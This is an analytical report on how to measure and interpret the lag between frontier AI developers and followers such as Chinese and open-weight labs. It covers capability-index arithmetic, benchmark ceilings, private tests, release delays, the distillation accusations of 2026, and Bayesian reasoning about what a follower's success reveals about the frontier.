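The 5% rule gives a reasonable minimum for how far behind the followers are, but a poor estimate of how far behind they probably are, because any uncertainty in the scores shortens the measured lag. The uncertainty was large, with a 90% interval of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the May data. The six-month figure is a better central estimate for forecasting.

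Different definitions of a tie also help explain why Chinese models appear to lag by seven months and open-weight models by only three or four. The October 2025 study counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie, whereas the comparison between countries counted only differences within one point. The sets of models differed somewhat too, since Llama 3.1 405B, which closed the gap for open-weight models, isn't Chinese.

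The remaining difference, between six months and seven, is small enough to come from rounding and the frontier's uneven progress. Dividing the gap by 14 points a year assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps when a company releases a new model. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 149.94 when Z.ai released it in April 2026, just short of GPT-5's 150.00. Under the strict rule it had not caught up with GPT-5, so its lag was eight months. With about one more point it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been less than five months, because the next big jump it had to match was Gemini 3 Pro, from November.

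The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, a level the frontier had passed with Gemini 3 Pro. It was five months behind on the day Moonshot released it and more than six months behind by the end of May, when it was still the best open-weight model with an ECI score. Estimates that count from one release to another, like those of CAISI and SemiAnalysis, measure the follower's lag when it is smallest. Epoch AI's averages include the time between releases.

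The same gap in points can mean different lags in different periods. Before reasoning models, when the frontier rose by 6 points a year, a 7-point gap was a lag of 14 months. At 14 points a year, it is a lag of six months.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

All of Epoch AI's estimates are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leaders were at the level of today's best follower. A forward-looking lag measures how long the followers will take to match today's best leader. People often quote the backward-looking lag when they want the forward-looking one.

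Once a follower has caught up, the forward-looking and backward-looking lags are the same length and differ only in the date they apply to. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months are the forward-looking lag for September 2024 and the backward-looking lag for January 2025. Nobody could have measured the forward-looking lag in September, because it depended on what DeepSeek did next.

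If leader and follower both improve steadily, the relation is simple:

backward-looking lag = gap / leader's pace

forward-looking lag = gap / follower's pace

Suppose the gap is 8 points and the leader gains 14 points a year. The backward-looking lag is 6.9 months. The follower will reach the leader's present level in 5.3 months if it gains 18 points a year, or in 9.6 months if it gains 10. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. That is a prediction about the follower's pace, so a six-month lag measured today wouldn't refute it.

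Averages of forward-looking lags are also biased if they include only the leaders' advances that followers have already matched. The recent advances in such a sample are all ones that followers matched quickly, because those that take longer haven't been matched yet. This makes followers appear to be speeding up even when they aren't.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era. Their evidence is thin, since three eras give only two comparisons, and the result depends on which model marks the start of an era. They start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because of its reliability, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to six.

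The measured lag depends as much on the choice of tests. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and it was an updated R1 that finally did so in May 2025. On the benchmarks where the original R1 matched o1-preview in January, it took half as long.

Matching the first model of an era also doesn't mean reaching the frontier. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Because the best model keeps improving, followers can match the first model faster in each era without getting any closer to the leaders.

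Other evidence conflicts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the lag as widening slightly between its two estimates, from three months to four. But the two studies used different methods, and the interval around the earlier estimate includes four months. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and that it had broadly held by December. That comparison is more useful because one institute tracked the same kind of ability throughout, but it covers only offensive hacking. The evidence isn't strong enough to say confidently that followers in general are catching up or falling back.

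### Why a small difference in scores means little

Commentators often describe a follower as "3%" or "6%" behind on a benchmark. These figures are hard to interpret because scores can't exceed 100%. As models approach the maximum, the difference between their scores shrinks even if the difference in ability stays the same.

The table uses the ECI formula to show the size of the effect on the ARC-AGI puzzles when a leader and a follower both improve but stay 5 ECI points apart.

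| Leader's ECI | Follower's ECI | Leader's expected score | Follower's expected score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 145 | 72% | 48% | 24 points |
| 155 | 150 | 88% | 72% | 16 points |
| 160 | 155 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 165 | 160 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

In every row, the leader's odds of solving a puzzle are about 2.8 times the follower's, and at 14 ECI points a year the follower is still a little over four months behind. Someone looking only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the follower had almost caught up. The gap in scores is also misleadingly small on a test that is too hard for both models, where both score close to zero.

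In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so these tests can hardly separate the two models. On ARC-AGI-2, where neither was near the maximum, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. When CAISI combined all its benchmarks on a scale without a ceiling, GPT-5.5 came out 460 points ahead, which means it had roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

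A difference in scores is informative only if we also know how steeply the score rises with ability at that point and how long ago the leaders reached the follower's score. A difference of 3 points might represent a week of progress on one test and six months on another.

### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark. They can train on similar problems, choose the version of a model that scores best, or let the questions end up in the training data. Followers seem to do this more than leaders, perhaps because high scores are their best way to attract attention. Meta's use of a special Maverick variant on LMArena was an unusually visible example.

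In the spring of 2026, the best open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. These figures come from measuring, separately for each score threshold, the time between a closed model first reaching a score of, say, 40% and an open-weight model reaching 40% on the same test.

Tuning for public tests probably isn't the whole explanation for the longer lag on private tests, because the private tests also covered different abilities. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, for example, so the longer lag may partly reflect weaker reasoning. Some of the private tests also weren't fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models reach high scores early and made the lag look longer.

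CAISI's two software tests allow a closer comparison. SWE-Bench Verified is public and asks a model to fix reported problems in well-known programs. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, in which the model rewrites a program in another language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public test and 44% on the private one, while GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. The ceiling on scores can't explain why the gap is wider on the private test, because GPT-5.5's advantage is also larger there when converted to odds, at about 4.5 to one compared with 1.5 to one on the public test. The tasks differ, so DeepSeek's model may just be weak at rewriting programs, but GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern, with 75% on the public test and 42% on the private one.

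CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas a developer can decide which results to publish. This probably partly explains why CAISI found a lag of eight months and DeepSeek's figures suggested two.

Private tests don't always show a longer lag. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) tested Moonshot's model on a new, fully private collection of office tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. Moonshot could not have trained on these tasks, yet Kimi K3 was rated 1543, second only to Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster therefore shouldn't automatically add four months to every public result.

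The most recent comparisons of Moonshot's models are just as mixed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. AISI found the same model comparable to Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks.

### Weak elicitation

Testers can also make a follower's model look worse than it is, because they tend to know more about which prompts and settings suit the leading models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics problems. Without it, the model's scores were 5–10% lower. That is a large loss near the top of the scale, where a fall from 98% to 91% more than quadruples the number of errors.

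Private tests are especially prone to this problem. To keep the questions secret, the owners of a test often run the model through another company that promises not to store data, instead of the Chinese developer's own service. That company may have set the model up badly, and small faults are hard to notice. Some of the difference between public and private benchmark results may therefore come from poor hosting. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

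The measured lag can also depend on how long a test lets each model work. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task to achieve its high rating on office work, and it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. A test that stops every model after the same amount of text may cut short a follower that needs longer to reach the same answer. A forecaster who wants to know the most a model can do should allow the extra time, but one who wants to know how efficiently a developer has built its model should not.

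In its government tests, CAISI also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but the public can't use those versions. The measured lag in hacking is therefore longer than the lag between the tools available to the public.

### Release delays and unreleased models

Researchers usually date a model by its release, although its developer may have finished training it months earlier. A leader that spends a long time on testing looks less far ahead than it is. A follower that releases at once looks closer. This is the main way that haste distorts the lag, and it can be corrected with simple arithmetic:

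lag in training = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days between finishing training Mythos and releasing Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Suppose a follower releases a matching model four months after the leader's release and two weeks after finishing its own training. If the leader waited 114 days, the true lag between the ends of training is 4 + 3.7 − 0.5, or about 7.2 months. If the leader waited 218 days, the lag is about 10.7 months.

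A follower could shorten its measured lag by three months just by cancelling three months of testing, without its engineers getting any better. The rushed model may score lower, because developers use part of that time to tune the model and fix faults. Even so, a forecaster who sees a careless developer closing in on a careful one should check whether either has changed its release habits before concluding that the follower has improved.

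Cloutier and colleagues argue that safety testing can't explain why catch-up times have fallen, since leaders also delayed their models in the past. The logic is sound, because testing would make followers look faster only if the delays had grown longer. But the evidence is weak. It includes only two delays, one of which relies on an assumed date, and neither is for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, the models that SemiAnalysis used to time the agentic era.

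Comparisons of released models also leave out any that a leader keeps private, but CAISI was able to test Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, so GLM-5.2's gap to Mythos Preview was almost twice its gap to GPT-5.5, the best released model. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Mythos Preview 80%. On CAISI's other hacking test, GPT-5.5 was ahead. Counting unreleased models can therefore widen the gap a lot in one area and hardly at all in another.

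### Using a lag in a forecast

When a follower reaches a given level, a forecaster can use the lag to estimate when the leaders reached it. That date was usually public already, so the estimate adds little to a forecast of the frontier. The lag is much more useful for predicting when an existing ability will become widely available. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, so the UK institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag implied that an open-weight model would match it in hacking between October and January. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

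A lag is particularly bad at revealing a slowdown. Suppose the leaders stopped improving today, with followers seven months behind and still advancing at their old pace. For the next seven months, each new follower would match a level the leaders had reached seven months earlier, so the lag would stay at seven months and then suddenly fall to zero. The gap in points would start to shrink at once, but only because the leaders' scores had stopped rising, which anyone could see without looking at the followers.

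The lag is still useful for deciding what to expect from a trailing developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier. But Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, and CAISI placed this one eight months behind, so it performed about as well as a forecaster should have expected. The gap was therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek's methods had run into a limit. The result was also almost equally probable whether or not the frontier was about to slow down, so it should hardly have changed a forecast.

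A follower's result is more informative when its lag differs greatly from the developer's usual lag. Changing the rule for ties moved Epoch AI's estimate of the lag by two months, and a one-point difference on the ECI could move GLM-5.1's lag by more than three months. A forecaster should therefore compare a developer's new model with its earlier ones on the same tests, using the same definition of catching up, and ignore a change of a month or two.

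## What does a follower's success say about the frontier?

DeepSeek is the best-known follower to have exceeded expectations. In December 2024 it released V3, a conventional pretrained model that it said cost less than $6 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Commentators widely called R1's release a Sputnik moment for American AI, as Just Security recalled a year later, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Investors who sold were betting that the leaders' advantage had vanished, or that AI developers would need fewer chips.

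### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different interpretation that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that V3 was the real innovation. DeepSeek had pushed the mixture-of-experts design further than before and had found better ways to manage the key-value cache, where a model stores its calculations about earlier text. On a set of tests from that period, scaled so that the best model scored 100, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

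R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning (RL) to V3. Amodei found this less interesting, because companies were still spending so little on RL that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore make a good reasoning model. The team behind the ARC-AGI puzzles was more impressed by R1-Zero, a sibling model that DeepSeek trained to reason with RL alone, without worked examples.

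The quoted $5.58 million covers the training run for DeepSeek's V3. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it leaves out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, or roughly 180 times the cost of the run. People who compared $6 million with the billions American companies spend were comparing one training run with a company's whole budget.

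A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a factor of two in cost. By Amodei's dates, V3 was seven to ten months newer. The expected difference in cost is then

2 × 4^(7/12) ≈ 4.5 to 2 × 4^(10/12) ≈ 6.3

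At those ratios, if V3 cost $5.58 million, Sonnet would have cost $25 million to $35 million, which fits what Anthropic disclosed. Amodei used a slightly longer interval, got a ratio of about eight, and called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

This conclusion depends on the guess that costs were falling fourfold a year. If they had been falling only twofold, the expected ratio would be 3.0 to 3.6, and DeepSeek would have been ahead of the trend. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down how surprising V3 was. But the basic comparison is sound, and it shows that V3 was impressive engineering, at most modestly ahead of the trend.

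Later events suggest that the investors who sold were wrong. OpenAI released o3 within three months of R1, and by the spring of 2026 DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues write that enthusiasm for AI spending soon recovered and that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The second claim is surely an exaggeration, but it fits R1's small effect on the leaders' business.

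Amodei was wrong to predict that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end quickly as everyone spent more on RL. By September 2026, eight developers, three of them Chinese, had models within eight points of the best on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). R1 should have changed expectations about how many companies could follow the leaders more than expectations about the leaders themselves.

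### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a similar stir in July 2026. It nearly matched the leading models on some tests but was far behind on others, especially hacking. Cloutier and colleagues thought K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success, and said it might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the products around it and because developers can easily train for public benchmarks.

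Within a week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless and said it came without evidence.

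A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The interval was longer than Xian's dates suggest, because Anthropic had first released Fable 5 about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is very little time to pretrain and finish a large model, but it is long enough to fine-tune an almost complete model on another model's answers, so the timing rules out only the strongest version of the accusation.

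The timing also doesn't rule out copying from older models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Anthropic described the exchanges as part of campaigns aimed at its Opus models and did not mention K3. The only attempt to copy from Fable that it described was by another Chinese company, Zhipu, which gave up. The public evidence therefore suggests Moonshot learned from Claude, but doesn't support the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5.

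### How advances spread

Distillation gets most of the attention, but followers also learn a lot from leaders' published research. By mid-2024, every major developer was publishing work on letting models compute for longer before they answer. OpenAI had also published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired the researcher Noam Brown. Cloutier and colleagues treat both as signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning, months before o1 appeared.

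Researchers also carry knowledge in their heads when they change jobs. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that the insights companies most want to protect may take only a sentence to state. Some knowledge is stolen. In 2023 an attacker took details of OpenAI's methods from its internal messages, and in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

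Just knowing that a method works is valuable. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but every competitor still learned from the release that reinforcement learning could produce large gains. A competitor could then put its people and chips into that idea instead of dividing them among many.

Training also gets cheaper for everyone. If costs fall by a factor of four each year, a company that tries to match a leader's model seven months later needs about 45% of what the leader spent, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

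Distillation began as a way to compress a large model into a smaller one, and Google still makes its Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Today developers often use it to produce training data. Toner stressed that a developer can't obtain a whole model this way. The developer can speed up or skip some stages of training, but still has to build and pretrain its own model.

### What the leaders disclosed in 2026

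OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation privately soon after R1 came out. In February 2026 it sent a memo to a US House committee saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to a request for comment, The News International reported.

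Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

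The September figures were much larger. The table shows Anthropic's minimum counts for five companies. The daily averages assume that the activity continued throughout each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
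| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the growth since February may come from better detection. The counts also include more than training examples. Zhipu used Claude to grade and clean data, Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, and Alibaba used Claude to help with its research. So a follower can also benefit from a leader by using the leader's model to help with research.

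These figures don't measure how much the followers gained. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 1% of the 30 trillion on which Meta trained Behemoth. At 10,000 tokens each, it would be 5%. That is a small addition to pretraining, but it could be a very large one to the later stages of training, where developers use far less data and care much more about its quality. Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gave no measurements.

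Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on distillation, and used this to defend export controls. Toner judged distillation unlikely to be the main cause. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures don't measure how much it contributed across China's AI industry. Toner's view seems safer until somebody compares similar models trained with and without a leader's outputs.

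The 2026 figures also provide little evidence about V3 and R1, which DeepSeek trained more than a year earlier. Just Security writes that it is now clear China's efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. Anthropic's counts can't establish that for these earlier models, though it may be true.

### What a copied success confirms

A follower's success is stronger evidence about some claims than others. The claim in the earlier worked example was that a training method's returns have fallen. A reliable developer had a 0.2 probability of success if the claim was true and 0.8 if it was false, so the leader's success lowers belief in the claim from 30% to 10%.

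A follower then reaches the same level. If it worked independently and is as reliable as the leader, its success has the same likelihood ratio, and the belief falls again, to 2.6%. But if it copied the leader, and copying works 90% of the time whether or not further scaling will yield gains, its success isn't evidence either way, and the belief should stay at 10%.

Forecasters usually don't know whether a follower copied. If the chance that it did is 50%, the follower succeeds with probability 0.55 if returns have fallen and 0.85 if they haven't. Its success then lowers a forecaster's probability that returns have fallen from 10% to 6.5%. If the chance of copying is 90%, that probability falls only to 9.1%. A forecaster who treats five copies of o1 as five more confirmations that RL will keep improving models therefore counts the same evidence six times.

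Successful copies are much better evidence that the leader's original result was real. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a leader's new method works, and suspects that if it doesn't, the leader's scores came from tuning for the tests. A follower that tries the method might have a 60% chance of doing well on different tests if the method works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The follower's success would then raise the forecaster's confidence from 80% to 96%. R1 was useful in this way because OpenAI had revealed little about o1, whereas DeepSeek described how it trained R1 and let anyone download the model.

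If a follower runs its own RL and gets gains similar to the leader's, it confirms that RL produces them. Training on the leader's answers shows only that another model can learn from those answers. A follower that does this might also inherit inflated scores if the leader had tuned its model for particular tests.

A successful copy usually costs less than the original, but that doesn't show the follower could make the next advance as cheaply. Suppose a leader spends $10 million on each of ten ideas, finds one that works, and spends $50 million on the final run, for a total of $150 million. Seven months later, a follower tests only the successful idea, for $10 million, and does the final run for $22 million because runs have become cheaper. It spends $32 million in total, about a fifth of what the leader spent. Most of the saving comes from skipping the nine failed ideas, and the follower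 can't skip such failures when it looks for the next advance itself.

For the same reason, matching a leader doesn't show that a follower could lead. It also doesn't show that the leader has reached a limit. When DeepSeek's V3 drew level with GPT-4o in December 2024, that did not show that the leaders had run out of ideas or that everyone was converging on the same limit. OpenAI had focused more on making GPT-4o cheaper and faster than GPT-4 than on making it smarter, according to Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek had caught up with a line of models that was improving little in capability while OpenAI worked on something else, releasing o1-preview three months before V3.

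### A follower that depends on the leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a simple model of this dependence in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The paper is about international agreements to pause AI development, and it needs an estimate of how quickly a follower could catch a leader that stopped. Gan divides the follower's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader. With a constant pace of research, the equation is

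follower's progress per month = a + δ × (F − F_B)

Here F is the leader's level of ability, F_B is the follower's, and a is the rate at which the follower progresses through its own research. The follower also closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. Once the gap is zero, the follower has nothing left to copy and progresses at rate a.

Suppose the leader gains 1.2 points a month, close to the recent pace on the ECI, and the follower is 7.2 points behind. Each month, the follower gains 0.24 points from its own research and another 0.96 from closing 13.3% of the gap. That also adds up to 1.2 points a month, so the follower stays six months behind.

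The next table shows what happens if the leader suddenly slows to half its pace or stops. The gap is in points, the follower's pace in points per month, and the lag in months.

| Months later | Gap, leader at half pace | Follower's pace | Lag | Gap, leader stopped | Follower's pace | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 1.20 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.20 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 6.5 |
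| 6 | 4.7 | 0.87 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.54 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.24 | 12.0 |

In both cases the follower slows down after the leader does. If the leader continues at half its old pace, the follower's pace eventually halves too. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after about a year and then continues at a fifth of its former pace.

Another follower might also be 7.2 points behind and gain 1.2 points a month, but entirely through its own research. When the leader stops, this follower catches up in six months and keeps improving at the same rate. Until then, nobody could use their scores to tell the two followers apart. A follower's steady progress is therefore weak evidence that progress would continue without the leader.

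In this example, the dependent follower's lag doubles to 12 months after the leader stops, then vanishes. The lag grows because the follower takes longer and longer to reach levels that the leader passed at a steady pace. Someone who watched only the lag during this period would think the leader was pulling away. The earlier case, in which the lag stayed constant after the leaders stopped, applies only to followers that can keep up their pace alone.

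### Calendar lag and catch-up time

Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, another name for the backward-looking lag, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. For constant a and δ, the catch-up time is

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap when the leader stops. In the example this gives 7.5 × ln 5, or 12.1 months, twice the calendar lag. For the independent follower the two are both six months. At their current pace, the forward-looking lag would also be six months for both followers. It is too short for the dependent one, whose pace falls as it runs out of things to copy.

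The calculation also works backwards. If a follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a stationary leader, it must get about 80% of its progress from the leader. The share would be 94% with a lag of four months and 58% with a lag of eight. In the paper's fuller model, where research speeds up as compute and capability grow, the share is 81%.

These percentages come from a model and don't measure how much Chinese developers have actually benefited from American ones. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. No leading developer is known to have stopped for a year, so the catch-up time hasn't been checked against a real case. The result also depends heavily on the follower's resources. In the same model, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to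 catch up.

The assumption that a follower absorbs a fixed fraction of the gap each month is also too simple. Followers learn in bursts, when a leader releases a model or a paper explains how it works, and they may learn nothing from a model that a leader keeps private. Leaders' efforts to block distillation could partly test how much followers depend on it. If leaders cut off access and followers slow down within months despite having the same chips and staff, distillation probably supplied much of their progress. If followers keep their pace, the other routes or their own research must matter more.

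### What would count as independent evidence

A follower provides independent evidence about the frontier when it does something it couldn't have learned from a leader, most clearly when it develops a new method. R1-Zero is a plausible example because DeepSeek did not give it reasoning to imitate. Its success supported the claim that RL could produce long chains of reasoning in a pretrained model, not just that a second company could reproduce o1's answers. But this evidence wasn't fully independent, since DeepSeek knew from o1 that RL was worth trying. The leaders may also have run the same experiment privately, in which case the result was new only to outsiders.

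A lead on a fresh, private test is harder to interpret, because the follower may still have learned the underlying skill from a leader's outputs. Copying could in principle explain K3's second place behind Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' office tasks, for example. A follower that did better on several fresh tests than every model it could have learned from would have to have added something of its own.

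Leaders' decisions to adopt a follower's technique are also informative, because leaders know their own methods and lose money if they choose badly. V3's efficiency improvements are the best candidate for such a case. Amodei called them "genuine and impressive", said that Anthropic had certainly noticed them, and expected American and Chinese developers to apply any they had not already discovered to much larger training runs. This is strong testimony from a competitor, but leading companies disclose so little about how they build their models that outsiders can't tell which of DeepSeek's techniques they adopted and which they already had.

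Even when leaders adopt a follower's technique, forecasters may have no reason to predict faster progress. If costs fall fourfold a year, a technique that halves them is worth six months of ordinary efficiency progress, but only to developers that didn't already have it. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds its own improvements, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and very occasionally by 10. The trend already includes discoveries of this size, so forecasters should expect faster progress only if followers start to contribute more or larger discoveries than they did while the trend was forming.

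## Which models belong in a trend of frontier progress?

A forecaster who compares a new model with the trend relies on someone's choice of which models to include in that trend. METR and Epoch AI include only models that set a record at release, which excludes most models from trailing developers. Researchers who study training efficiency often end up with nearly the opposite sample, because trailing developers disclose their training compute more often than leading developers do.

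### Fitting only the records

METR includes a model in a trend only if its time horizon is longer than that of every earlier model (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). In METR's first collection, 17 of 33 models met this condition, and in its January 2026 collection, 11 of 14 did. Epoch AI is more selective in practice, since its two trend lines use 23 of the more than 200 models with scores.

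The rule makes sense if the question is what the best AI system can do, because a weak new model doesn't make the best existing one worse. In July and August 2026, developers released models that scored from 145 to 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightest models, scored lowest. An average of all releases would fall if companies released more small models, even if their large ones kept improving.

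Whether a model counts as a record depends on the measure and the category. Grok 4 set a record on METR's measure but not on the ECI. GPT-4.5 counts as a record in Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning, although o1, a reasoning model, had scored five points higher two months earlier. Small differences in score can also decide whether a model counts. GPT-5 Pro counts fully because it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, while Claude Opus 5 doesn't count because it fell 0.9 points short of the record in July 2026.

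### What the records leave out

Meta's Behemoth appears in neither trend because Meta never released it. Every failed run that a developer kept private is missing for the same reason. A list of record-setting models contains only successes, so a forecaster who wants to know how often larger training runs succeed also needs data on the failures.

A list of records also leaves out the time since the last one. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had held the ECI record for 84 days, the longest wait since March 2025. Epoch AI's trend line had by then risen to 165.2, nearly three points above the best model. Refitting the line that day would have given the same slope as in June, because without a new record there was no new point to fit. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so this pause was not a plateau. But a real plateau would look the same for the first few months, so a forecaster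 should check how far the best model is below the line.

Some models that would have set records are missing from the trends because nobody tested them. METR doesn't evaluate every leading model, and public leaderboards have gaps too. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, METR's earliest data point was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its family. Claude 3 Opus had come out a week before and would probably have scored much higher. Starting the trend line too low would make it too steep.

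### More competitors, higher records

The best of ten equally able developers will usually score higher than the best of two. If each developer's result is an independent draw from the same bell curve, adding developers raises the expected best result but leaves the expected average unchanged. The table assumes the curve has a standard deviation of 3 ECI points, which is about the standard deviation of the best scores of the nine developers compared earlier, as of September 2026.

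| Number of developers | Expected best result, in standard deviations above average | In ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |

Going from two developers to ten raises the expected record by 2.9 points, even if nobody's methods improve. That is about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. If the change took two years, it would add about 1.5 points a year to the trend. Going from ten to twenty adds only one more point. In reality, developers aren't equally able, so a newcomer far behind the leaders adds almost nothing to the expected record.

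This gain is real in the sense that the best model is better and people can use it. A forecaster would go wrong only by attributing the whole rise to better methods or more compute, and then expecting it to continue after companies have stopped entering the field.

The arrival of more companies doesn't seem to explain much of the recent trend, because OpenAI alone improved at almost exactly the same pace. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records since September 2024, and a line through those ten rises by 14.1 points a year. It may have tried more models in private over that period, though, which would have the same effect as more companies competing.

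### Luck in the top score

Part of a record score is often measurement error, as with the highest-scoring of many variants on LMArena. If ten models were equally good and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 3 points too high. Errors on the ECI are partly shared between models, so a record ECI score is probably inflated by less than this.

Luck can also create records when nothing is improving. Suppose developers release twenty equally good models in a row, all with 2-point errors in their scores. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, and the last record will be nearly 4 points above the models' true level. A line through the records would keep rising for a while after progress had stopped. But at the recent pace, 4 points is about three months of progress, so luck couldn't make a plateau look like progress for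 long.

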